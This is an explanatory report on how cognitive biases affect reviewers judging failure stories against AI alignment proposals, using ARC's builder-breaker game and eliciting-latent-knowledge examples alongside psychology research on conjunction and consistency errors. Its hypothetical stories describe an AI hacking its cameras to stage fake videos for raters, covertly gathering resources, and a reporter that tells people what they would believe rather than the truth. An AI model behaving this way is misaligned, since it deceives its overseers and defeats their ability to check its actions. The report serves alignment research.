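# Cognitive biases in judging detailed failure stories about AI alignment proposals

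## What a reviewer of an alignment proposal is asked to judge

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build them intend. This is difficult partly because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training gradually adjusts the parameters of a neural network, a very large mathematical function, until its outputs score well on some measure. Developers cannot simply inspect the finished network to learn what it will do in situations that training never covered. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, expects that scaling up present techniques far enough would lead to severe misalignment.

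An alignment proposal is a proposed method for making an AI system do roughly what its developers intend. It is usually a training procedure that specifies which data to collect, what to reward, and what to check before the system acts. Before trying a proposal on today's systems, some researchers test it on paper by trying to tell a failure story, which is a sequence of events in which the developers follow the proposal and the AI system still ends up dangerously misaligned. If someone can tell a failure story that holds up, the researchers drop or revise the proposal.

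*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues for judging proposals on paper as well as by experiment, mainly because experiments may reveal some failures too late. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work well for years and then break down quickly once they can, with no clear warning until the danger is close. Trials on today's weaker systems could miss that kind of failure altogether. It is also often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in general, so a researcher can discard ten bad ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Experiments are still needed. Paul Christiano expected in 2021 that even a method with no known failure story would need a great deal of practical work afterwards, and he put the chance of finding such a method at all at 25 to 50 percent.

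### A proposal and the story against it

One of Christiano's examples from 2021 is a simple one, which this report calls the video-rating proposal. An AI system observes the world through cameras and acts on it through motors. Developers train a network to predict what the cameras will show if the system takes a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate how good each future looks, and a second network learns to predict their ratings. When deployed, the system searches for a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly.

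The proposal has real appeal. Nobody has to write down a definition of a good future, and the raters do not need to follow a complicated plan, only to look at where it leads. Christiano's failure story against it has four steps:

1. The predicting network comes to understand reality better than the human raters do.
2. Some of the available plans gain influence over the world in ways that are obvious to the network and invisible to the raters.
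3. Such influence can be used to hack the cameras, so that the predicted video shows a fiction that convinces anyone who watches it.
4. The fiction can look much better than any future that could really happen, so the search settles on a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to stage the fiction.

The developers in this story follow the method correctly. The search is for the video with the best rating, and faked videos are among the candidates. Christiano thought this kind of failure was fairly likely eventually, but far from certain and perhaps a long way off. He still rejected the proposal because he could find no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world, which is roughly what people who work this way mean by "plausible".

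### One round of builder and breaker

ARC's 2021 report presents this back-and-forth as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who tells a story in which the method fails. One person can play both roles, and Christiano described his own research as alternating between them.

The report's first round starts from a proposal similar to the video-rating one. An AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The AI searches over sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each sequence, and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

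Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, or it could not forecast what a tampered camera will show. So perhaps developers could train the system to report what it knows. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and the round is about the obvious first method for solving it.

In the first step, the builder proposes attaching a second output, the reporter, to the predictor and training it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The builder would train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers honestly when they can't be sure.

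In the second step, the breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the method might fail. In this test case, the predictor and the people who label the training data reason with different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space.

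In the third step, the builder returns to describe the reporter that training ought to produce in this world. The report calls it the direct translator. It converts what the predictor has inferred into the variables people use, and answers from those. If the diamond is gone, it answers that it is gone, whatever the video shows.

In the fourth step the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This reporter, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. It gives the same answers as the direct translator on the training data, because those data contain only cases that people get right. (If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.) The two reporters' answers differ only when the system finds a form of tampering that no person could detect from the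 video, which is the case the developers were worried about.

For the breaker to win, Christiano and colleagues require an argument that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a good case, but a thief replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a robbery.

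In the fifth step, the builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder may ask for more detail and look for an inconsistency in the answers, or may argue that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to come up with a new counterexample. Otherwise, the builder proposes a new method, often after a last attempt to repair the old one.

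A reviewer might object that no real network will reason with a tidy Bayes net. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that a real model would be messier, but expresses doubt that the mess would make honesty easier to train. It also holds that a method should not fail in a simple case that could exist, however unlikely. The breaker wins this round because two reporters fit the data equally well, and nobody has an argument that training would pick the right one.

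Later rounds include claims that are harder to settle. In one, the builder suggests that AI assistants could teach people everything the SmartVault system has learned, and the breaker answers that training such assistants might take far more computation than training the SmartVault system itself. Christiano and colleagues say only that this looks plausible on the surface. They add that a builder could legitimately challenge it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything a trained network can learn. They had no such argument, so the counterexample stood.

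In practice the players rarely spell out either the method or the story in full. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof, expecting that someone could formalise it if necessary. When they find a vague story hard to make precise, they take it as a warning that they have trusted their intuitions too far. The comparison is fair as a statement of aims, but a story about the future of AI can never be as precise as a formal proof, because there is always more of the world to specify. The reviewer, whichever of the two roles they also play, therefore has to judge whether the story is detailed enough and coherent.

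Asking for detail gives a reviewer more chances to catch a contradiction in a failure story. For example, Christiano suggested that a story against the video-rating proposal could spell out how the system fools people, perhaps by changing some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. But such details also make the story easier to picture, and psychologists have found that people can rate a more detailed story as more probable even though the added details can only make it less so.

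The game and the video-rating story are both from 2021, and ARC's daily work has since changed. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 announcement, Christiano says the current plan is to find mechanistic explanations of how trained networks produce their behaviour, use them to predict what a network will do in new situations, and train it based on those predictions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, describes the hope of estimating from a network's internal workings how often it would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to appear in tests.

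### Conjunctions, disjunctions and three influences on judgement

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true: the train is late and it is raining. Probability theory puts a firm limit on conjunctions. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If a train is late on 20 mornings in 100, there can be at most 20 mornings when the train is late and it rains, because the train is late on every one of them. The probability that events A and B both happen is P(A) multiplied by the probability of B given A, so adding another event either lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction error.

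Christiano's four-step story is a conjunction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer gives the first step a probability of 80 percent and each later step 80 percent given the ones before it. Each step then looks likely, but the whole story has a probability of about 41 percent.

A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things is true, for example that the train is late because of a signal fault, a missing driver, or a tree on the line. A disjunction is at least as probable as its most probable member, and it can be much more probable. A journey with ten independent ways of going wrong, each with a probability of 5 percent, goes wrong about 40 percent of the time. The failure of a proposal is a disjunction, since one true failure story is enough for it to fail, while each story is a conjunction of steps. Plans for building a solution have the same structure. Alignment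 Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* distinguishes research problems whose parts combine "conjunctively", so that all of them need solving, from those whose parts combine "disjunctively", where solving any one is enough. An optimistic account of how a method will succeed can be a long conjunction too.

People seldom do this arithmetic in their heads. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two of the shortcuts that people use instead. One is representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles one's idea of a typical case. For example, amateurs who read music outnumber professional musicians many times over, but someone who sees a train passenger reading an orchestral score and tapping out the rhythm may conclude that she is a professional because she looks like one. A failure story can likewise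 seem more likely than it is if it resembles what people expect an AI disaster to look like.

The other is availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples or causes come to mind. After a burglary next door, people think burglary is more common than they did the week before, but they hardly think about kitchen fires if no neighbor has had one lately. The shortcut often works because common things are usually easy to recall, but ARC's report gives an example of how it fails. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the SmartVault's camera. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checking for tampering thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reviewer searching for failure stories can likewise miss the one that matters because it didn't come to mind.

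Vividness is a property of a description, while availability is a mental shortcut. A vivid account is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally gripping. A friend's story of breaking down on a motorway at night, with two children in the back, may put a buyer off a make of car that thousands of owners rated as reliable in a survey. Vividness and availability often go together because people tend to remember striking stories, but a dull cause can also come to mind easily if someone came across it yesterday.

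### Two ways for a review to go wrong

A reviewer makes a false rejection by turning down a proposal that meets the chosen standard, and a false acceptance by passing one that does not. With the video-rating proposal, a false rejection would mean that researchers gave up a sound method because nobody noticed a contradiction in the four-step story, and that no other failure story works either. A false acceptance would mean that the reviewer dismissed the story, or never thought of it, and developers went on to build the system. A false acceptance is probably far worse for a very capable system, but false rejections also do harm if they discard the few good ideas anyone has.

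Both definitions depend on the standard. In ARC's game, a single consistent failure story is enough to rule out a method, even if the story is improbable, so reviewers will reject methods that would probably have worked. These are not false rejections, because the methods do fall short of the standard ARC chose. One can think that standard too demanding, but a reviewer with flawless judgement who applied it would reject the same methods.

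This report examines the reviewer's judgement, with the standard held fixed. Review is too harsh if it produces more false rejections than unbiased judgement would, and too lax if it produces more false acceptances. The known errors in judgement push in different directions. If added detail makes a failure story more convincing than it should be, reviewers are more likely to reject proposals they should accept. They are more likely to accept proposals they should reject if they give too little weight to causes of failure that nobody has named. Does human judgement, on balance, push the review of alignment proposals toward one of these errors, and if so, which?

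## Deciding what counts as plausible

Before judging a failure story, a reviewer has to decide what would make it count against the proposal. ARC uses the consistency standard, under which a story is plausible if someone could fill in its details without contradicting anything known, however unlikely the result. The alternative is the probability standard, which requires a story to be likely enough to count. Christiano's story against the video-rating proposal does fairly well on both, though he rejected the proposal based on the story's consistency alone.

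Nobody has failure rates for AI systems that do not exist yet, so a reviewer who wants a probability must rely largely on intuition. The consistency standard avoids this problem and lets a researcher study a very simple case without first showing that it is typical. Theoretical computer scientists similarly might test a graph algorithm (one that works on points joined by links) on two dense clusters joined by only two links, without asking how often such a graph turns up. Christiano also points to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. This comparison seems apt because an attacker looks for the rare case, and an AI system that searches a huge number of plans for the best-looking video may end up doing the same.

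Consistent failure stories are easy to write, so a proposal that must rule them all out faces a very demanding standard. Christiano accepted that it might be impossible for any method to meet it. The standard also doesn't help anyone rank the methods that fail it. A method that would go wrong in one future in a million and a method that would go wrong in half of them both have a consistent failure story, so the reviewer rejects both. A developer who has to pick one of them, or decide whether to build the system at all, needs at least a rough idea of how likely failure is. That means choosing a threshold and trusting the reviewer's sense of likelihood enough to apply it. It seems reasonable to use consistency when searching for new methods, where little is lost by dropping an idea, and probability when deciding whether to deploy one.

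The consistency standard also depends on judgment, because somebody has to decide what counts as known. Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and rules out every story that violates it. He is also willing to rule out stories that work only because the AI system is too weak, for example because it can't speak a natural language.

### What one detailed version proves

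Take the general story that an AI system hacks its cameras and nobody notices, and call it G. There are many ways it could happen. The system might change a configuration file, or trick a technician into installing faulty software, and each of these could go differently in a thousand small respects. Call the fully detailed versions D₁, D₂ and so on. If no two of them can happen together, and between them they cover every way for G to happen, then

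P(G) = P(D₁) + P(D₂) + P(D₃) + …

If a reviewer finds that D₁ is consistent, then G is possible, because D₁ is one way for G to happen. The reviewer learns almost nothing about how probable G is, only that it is at least as probable as D₁. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 versions, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. G then has a probability of 20 percent, but if D₁ is the only consistent version, that falls to 0.02 percent. A reviewer who has looked only at D₁ can't tell which is the case.

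Under the consistency standard, the reviewer uses detail to test a story, filling in D₁ to see whether a contradiction appears. This involves no conjunction error, because the reviewer never has to claim that D₁ is more probable than G.

But a reviewer may slip from one standard to the other halfway through, working out a detailed version, finding it coherent, and concluding that the failure will probably happen. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found something close to this when they asked people to evaluate explanations for inconsistent facts. For example, a friend goes to fetch the car and should be back in a minute, but after fifteen minutes he hasn't returned. A possible explanation is that the battery was flat, so the car wouldn't start. Participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone, though the two together can't be more probable than either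 one. They seem to have rated the explanation as more probable because it made sense of the facts. These puzzles were about everyday events, not AI, but a failure story also makes sense of a bad outcome by supplying causes for it.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone hears the version with the configuration file, thinks that this exact chain of events is absurdly unlikely, and dismisses the whole idea that the system could hack its cameras. They are right about D₁ but have shown nothing about G, which could still have a probability of 20 percent. A breaker who adds detail at the reviewer's request is especially likely to have their idea dismissed this way, since each added detail makes the version being discussed less probable. To argue that G is improbable, the reviewer needs a reason that applies to all the versions, or at least to those that account for most of their combined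 probability.

### A story that failed and was repaired

One of Christiano's examples, about a method called imitative generalization, shows that a contradiction in one version doesn't refute the general story either. Ordinary training finds whatever model of the world predicts the data well, even if no person can understand it. Imitative generalization instead searches for a model that people can understand with help from AI assistants, that seems plausible to them, and that lets them predict the same data. The hope is that they can then see for themselves whether someone is hacking a camera.

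In Christiano's failure story, the AI system learns an atom-level model of the world and predicts everything else, including what people do, by simulating the atoms. The simulation includes the computer that stores the training videos, so the system can predict a video by reading the bits off the simulated computer. It never has to learn which atoms make up a diamond or a thief.

Now suppose people search for a model that predicts the same videos. The model must contain all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about how the atoms relate to diamonds would make it more complicated without improving its predictions. The added complexity would lower its prior probability (how probable it is before anyone looks at the data), so the search favours a model without those facts. People who adopt that model can predict what the camera will show but still can't tell whether the diamond is there.

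After a little inspection, Christiano decided that this story was inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world the system would have to simulate, and a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself.

Christiano then repaired the story. A system that can't simulate everything must reason about parts of the world more roughly, but its concepts could still be lower-level than people's, or alien to them. People who adopted such a model would face the same difficulty. Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen, but allowed that refining it further might reveal other contradictions. Later in 2021, Christiano and colleagues used a similar counterexample against the same method, in which the Bayes net that predicts best may have no variables for familiar things like diamonds and robbers. They did not think this settled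 the matter. People who could inspect the new net might quickly recognise which parts correspond to everyday objects, but the researchers did not yet have the account they wanted of how people would know the correspondence was right.

The contradiction Christiano found was real, but it depended on the complete simulation, which the general story didn't need. However, the repaired claim, "it uses concepts unlike ours", is much harder to check than "it simulates every atom", which a reviewer can compare with what is known about computers. If a breaker answers every contradiction by making the story vaguer, the story may survive only because it no longer contains anything a reviewer could contradict. Reviewers therefore need to press for detail on the repaired version at least as much as on the original.

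### A story that fits every proposal

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, put a harder problem to Christiano in an online exchange about the method. He suspected that a breaker could use the same story against every proposal, namely that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a system learns or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. Christiano replied that a story should end with something bad happening. So Shah wrote a template that does:

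- Developers train a model to do some task, and there is a circumstance that they fail to consider.
- The model learns a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that works in every circumstance they did consider but not in that one.
- The circumstance arises, and the model does something unsafe.

Shah did not claim that this was probable. He also admitted that he usually couldn't name the circumstance and the heuristic, or at least not ones that developers with good AI assistance would not have thought of, since they could presumably think of anything he could. But he saw no contradiction between the template and what he knew about the world, so it seemed to meet Christiano's standard. To rule it out, developers would have to prove that the system never misfires under any circumstances, which Shah thought close to impossible.

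Christiano begins, in a sense, from the trivial story that the algorithm doesn't work and then something bad happens, and he uses the rest of the search to find out whether that story is plausible. He usually starts by describing the model that training produced. For the story to work, this model has to behave well on the training data and then kill people in some new situation. He might then try to rule the story out by showing that a different model would do even better in training or would be easier to learn. If the details contradict each other, he backtracks.

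Requests for more detail could go on forever, because a complete story would specify every parameter of the network, and there may be billions. Christiano answered that he may press for more detail in any direction, but only a limited number of times before he has to "admit that it seems plausible enough". Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce this part, at least not yet. He added that he was describing his own abilities, not the quality of the method.

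Shah's template covers every failure in which developers overlook something, so it is possible if any of those failures is possible. A breaker who offers it claims that a consistent, detailed version exists but doesn't produce one. Christiano does not always require the details either. He sometimes accepts an argument that they must exist, for example that a big enough model could certainly compute some quantity, and sometimes he is "just pretty convinced for heuristic reasons". The difference between his stories and Shah's template is therefore one of degree.

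In practice, a story meets the consistency standard when a reviewer has looked for a contradiction for a while and not found one. Two careful reviewers could stop looking at different points and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake in logic. They could reduce such disagreements by agreeing beforehand on the details every story must include, such as what the model learned and why training would favour it, but they would still have to judge whether those details fit together.

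### How well people notice contradictions

*How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, 2004) uses a passage from *Robinson Crusoe* to illustrate how readers miss an inconsistency when enough text separates its parts. Crusoe takes off his clothes, swims out to his wrecked ship, and soon after climbing aboard fills his pockets with biscuit. The paper also explains why nobody could check a long description completely. A hundred simple statements, each either true or false, allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. In the worst case one would have to check them all, which would take more than 40 quadrillion years at a million per second.

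According to one theory, people take a shortcut and try to imagine one situation in which every statement in a description is true. If they can, they call the description consistent. To save memory, they mostly leave out whatever would have to be false in that situation, which should lead to predictable errors.

Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and colleagues (2000), in *Illusions in Reasoning About Consistency*, tested the theory on 522 Italian school leavers, all applicants to a selective university college in Pisa. They read 16 sets of three short statements about ordinary objects and decided, with as much time as they wanted, whether all three could be true together. In half the sets, two of the statements had the form "if there isn't an apple then there is a banana". The other sets were logically equivalent but used the form "there is an apple or there is a banana", which calls more possibilities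 to mind. With the "if" wording, people correctly judged 93 percent of the consistent sets and 85 percent of the inconsistent ones. With the "or" wording, the figures fell to 74 and 73 percent.

A second experiment used pairs of statements chosen to exploit the neglect of what is false. One pair had this form:

- There is a pin or a bolt on the table, or both, or else there is a bolt and a nail.
- There is a bolt and a nail on the table.

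"Or else" here means that one half of the sentence is true and the other is false. If there is a bolt and a nail, both halves are true, so the two statements contradict each other. Only 2 percent of participants got this right. When the second statement was that there is a pin and a bolt, which is consistent with the first, 99 percent were right. Across all the pairs that looked consistent but were not, people averaged 9 percent correct, against 96 percent on control problems. They also made the opposite error, averaging 20 percent correct on pairs that looked contradictory but were not, against 86 percent on controls.

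If people read "or else" as allowing both halves to be true, the usual answer to the pin-and-bolt problem is correct. But that reading can't explain why people see contradictions in pairs that have none, because it only adds possibilities. *Models of Consistency* (Legrenzi, Girotto and Johnson-Laird, 2003) reports follow-up experiments by the same group, one of which replaced "or else" with the plain instruction that only one of the assertions is true. The illusions persisted, according to the summary by Johnson-Laird and colleagues. In another experiment, 459 participants got 27 percent of the trick problems and 86 percent of the controls right, and only 11 people went against the trend.

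Another result from those follow-ups may matter more for failure stories. Participants judged whether descriptions of an object, such as a chair, were consistent. They were right 97 percent of the time when the first chair people were likely to imagine fitted the whole description, but only 39 percent of the time when it did not and they had to imagine another. A reviewer who gives up on a failure story because one way of filling it in leads to a contradiction is making the same kind of mistake. Christiano would have made it if he had stopped at the computer that can't simulate itself.

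Kunze, Khemlani and colleagues (2010), in *Illusions of consistency in quantified assertions*, found the pattern again with statements about groups, such as "all of the artists are barbers". Their 28 participants, recruited online and without training in logic, got 29 percent of the trick problems right and 80 percent of the controls. People were more prone to wrongly judge statements consistent than inconsistent. On the "or else" problems, they correctly identified only 7 percent of the disguised contradictions, compared with 36 percent of the consistent pairs that looked contradictory. One reason the researchers suggest is that a single imagined situation is enough to show consistency, whereas showing inconsistency requires ruling out every situation.

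None of this gives an error rate for alignment review. The psychologists designed these problems to mislead, and a contradiction in a failure story is more likely to involve facts about computers or training than the meaning of "or else". Alignment researchers also know more about their subject than the participants knew about logic. But their stories have many more parts, most of them unstated, and there is no answer key. Reviewers who find three sentences difficult are unlikely to be reliable on a description of several pages.

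Repairing a story may make its contradictions harder to notice. In five studies reported in *Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012), people who had explained an inconsistency were then worse at detecting it. People who had only judged which of the events was more surprising showed no such effect. Explaining the inconsistency seems to have led participants to treat a general rule as allowing exceptions, so they no longer saw a conflict. A breaker who has just explained away a contradiction is in a similar position, so it would be sensible to have someone else check the repaired story.

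In Yang and Johnson-Laird's *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning* (2000), the illusions disappeared when people worked out both what would make each premise true and what would make it false. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird, in *Illusions in modal reasoning*, got a smaller improvement by telling people to check their conclusions against the rule that only one premise was true. A reviewer of a failure story could similarly write beside each step what it rules out. Beside "the system simulates every atom", the reviewer might write that no computer in the simulated world can be the one running the simulation. The remedy worked on short puzzles, and applying it to every step of a long story would take a lot of patience.

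### The feeling that one could fill in the details

Nobody fills in every detail of a failure story, so a reviewer at some point relies on a feeling that the rest could be filled in. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a reason to distrust that feeling, the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of devices and natural phenomena, and the ratings dropped after people wrote out an explanation. Keil (2003) describes people as greatly surprised at their own ignorance.

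When Rozenblit and Keil used the same method with facts, such as the names of capital cities, or with the plots of films, the drop was much smaller, and with procedures such as baking a cake there was no drop, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the effect. The blog post *The illusion of understanding* (Skeptophilia, 2015) quotes their finding that explicitly warning people about the test made the drop smaller but did not remove it, so surprise at being tested explains at most part of it.

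Later studies have reproduced the effect. Mills and Keil (2004) tested 48 children in each of three school grades and found that second and fourth graders clearly overestimated how well they understood mechanical devices. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding an unrelated one. So trying to explain one thing may make people more modest about their understanding in general.

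These experiments measured how people rate their own knowledge, not whether they accept incoherent stories. Still, the illusion seems likely to matter when a reviewer stops asking for detail. A failure story combines a plot with claims about mechanisms, and people judge their knowledge of plots fairly well but tend to overrate their understanding of mechanisms. A reviewer who can retell the four steps of the video-rating story may mistake this for knowing how a plan could hack a camera. The builder can make the same mistake about why training would produce an honest reporter. People in Rozenblit and Keil's studies discovered that they had overrated themselves when they tried to write the explanation down, which is a good reason for Christiano to keep pressing for details even when both players feel sure of the answer.

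## Judging one story: how added detail raises apparent probability

The details that help a reviewer catch contradictions in a story can also distort their sense of how likely it is. This distortion matters mainly under the probability standard.

### Poland, an earthquake and a killing

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a study in which 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 estimated how likely certain events were in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations.

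The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break in relations alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.) But every future with both an invasion and a break includes a break, so the estimate for the break alone should have been at least as high.

The two averages differ by a factor of about 3.4, which understates the inconsistency because relations could also break for reasons unrelated to Poland. If an invasion accounted for half of the total probability of a break, the estimates would be inconsistent by a factor of nearly seven.

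Tversky and Kahneman found the same kind of error among 245 students at the University of British Columbia, who estimated the probability of a deadly flood in 1983. Different students again saw each version. The average estimate was 2.2 percent for a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. It was 3.1 percent for an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly, although the first description already includes floods in California and floods caused by earthquakes.

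Two questions about oil produced a smaller gap than the Polish pair. The average estimate was 0.22 percent for a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent for that fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people who read only about the fall in consumption thought of a price rise anyway, so naming it made less difference.

A failure story usually gives a reason why the AI system does something harmful, and another of the 1983 experiments tested the effect of stating a reason. 171 students read about John P., a mild-mannered but secretive businessman with a smuggling conviction, who was under police investigation. They ranked four possible conclusions of the investigation by probability. One was that he had killed an employee, and half of the students saw this item with the added words "to prevent him from talking to the police".

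Twenty-three percent of the students who read about the killing with no motive given ranked it as more likely than John P. being a drug addict. When the motive was added, 50 percent did. Yet the version with the motive excludes other reasons he might have had for killing the employee, such as revenge or self-defence.

From several problems of this type, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a stated motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act under three conditions:

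- The motive offers a reasonable explanation of the act.
- It seems fairly likely in its own right.
- It isn't obvious, meaning that people do not think of it as soon as they hear about the act.

In the video-rating story, the AI system hacks its cameras because a faked video can earn a better rating than any real one. This reason seems to meet all three criteria. It explains the hacking, it is easy to believe, and many people would probably think first of malice or an outside attacker instead. A reviewer may therefore find the story with this reason more probable than the bare claim that the system ends up hacking its cameras, although that claim covers every possible reason.

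### Resemblance, causes and support

The best-known conjunction problem is about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

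Tversky and Kahneman explain this by representativeness. Linda does not sound like a typical bank teller, and adding that she is a feminist makes the statement fit her better. Other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. The average ranks for resemblance and probability were almost the same (correlation 0.98). When the researchers removed the description of Linda and called her only a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone followed the conjunction rule.

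People can wrongly judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, even in a subject they know well. Two groups of practising physicians, 103 in all, ranked by probability the symptoms that certain patients might have. One patient had a blood clot in her lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Across the problems, an average of 91 percent of the physicians ranked a typical and an untypical symptom together as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. Another 24 physicians discussed their own errors on these problems afterwards, and most appeared surprised and dismayed. Alignment researchers may make the same error despite their knowledge of machine learning.

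Resemblance explains the forecasts less naturally, since an invasion of Poland doesn't make a diplomatic crisis more typical of anything in particular. Tversky and Kahneman propose that the strength of the link between cause and effect influences these judgments. To test this, they told 115 students that Mr. F. had been picked by chance from a health survey of adult men. Of these students, 58 percent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The researchers then removed the link by changing the added detail to say that an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55. The error rate fell to 29 percent, even though the separate probabilities of the heart attack and of the age were the same in both versions.

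Their explanation is that people more naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A forecaster who reads about Poland may think relations would very probably break if Russia invaded. That high probability acts as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the final estimate towards it even if the forecaster never meant to use it.

A different explanation is that people answer the wrong question, giving the probability of the effect given the cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with another version of the health survey. Students who estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack gave an average answer of 59 percent. Students who made the conjunction error when estimating what percentage of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack gave an average of 45 percent. That was too high, but clearly lower than it would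 have been if they had all answered the wrong question.

People might also average the probabilities of the parts instead of multiplying them. An average of two probabilities can't be higher than both, but some people's answers were. In a problem about a college runner, 48 percent of 96 students thought that running a fast second half and finishing the mile in under four minutes was more probable than either event considered separately. Averaging may still explain some errors, particularly when people are given the probabilities of the parts as numbers.

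Katya Tentori and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2013. They argued that a detail misleads people when the evidence supports it, meaning that the evidence makes the detail more probable than it would otherwise be. A detail can be probable without such support. Linda very probably owns an umbrella, but nothing in her description makes that more likely for her than for anyone else. Her student politics do make it more likely that she is a feminist. Tentori and colleagues would therefore expect "bank teller and feminist" to mislead people more than "bank teller who owns an umbrella", even if more women like Linda own umbrellas than are active feminists. In their experiments, details that the evidence supported led to more errors than details that were merely probable.

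For a failure story, this account suggests being wary of details that seem to follow from what came before. The AI system in the video-rating story almost certainly runs in a large data centre, but adding that detail doesn't make the story more persuasive. Adding that the system stages a fiction for its raters does, because the reader already knows that it searches for highly rated videos. A well-supported detail lowers a story's probability less than an arbitrary one would, but it is a mistake to think that it raises the probability.

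### Did people misread the question?

Critics have argued that many of these answers are not errors, because people understood the question differently from the psychologists. Someone who sees "Linda is a bank teller" beside "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter statement to mean that she is not a feminist. On that reading, choosing the longer statement would not violate the rules of probability.

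Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the reply that most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even if they protested as students, so the shorter statement should still be more probable on this reading. Tversky and Kahneman also tested the objection in several ways. They gave some people a list with only the plain bank teller and others a list with only the feminist one, so neither list had a contrast that could suggest "not a feminist". The feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable, averaging 3.3 against 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. In another version, the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57 percent of people still rated it as less probable. Of the 62 physicians asked about this, 60 said they had taken a listed symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only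 one.

People might also treat a question about probability as a request for the most useful answer. A forecast of inflation between 6 and 9 percent is more informative than one between 3 and 12 percent, but more likely to be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a preference for informative statements may make the error more tempting. They don't think this preference fully explains the error, because people also made it when they only had to choose a bet.

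In one such experiment, students bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up. They could choose red-green-red-red-red, or the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but the extra green makes it look more like the output of a mostly green die. Among 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence.

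The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection in the 1990s. He argued that the error largely disappears when people estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. He also denied that a single event has a probability at all, so in his view a wrong answer about one woman breaks no rule of probability. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* follows the dispute through both sides' papers.

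Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had themselves discovered the effect of frequencies, and that it is strong mainly when people can compare the two answers. They asked Stanford students about 1,000 women like Linda. Of the students who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64 percent gave consistent answers. When different students estimated each number, the estimates were significantly higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

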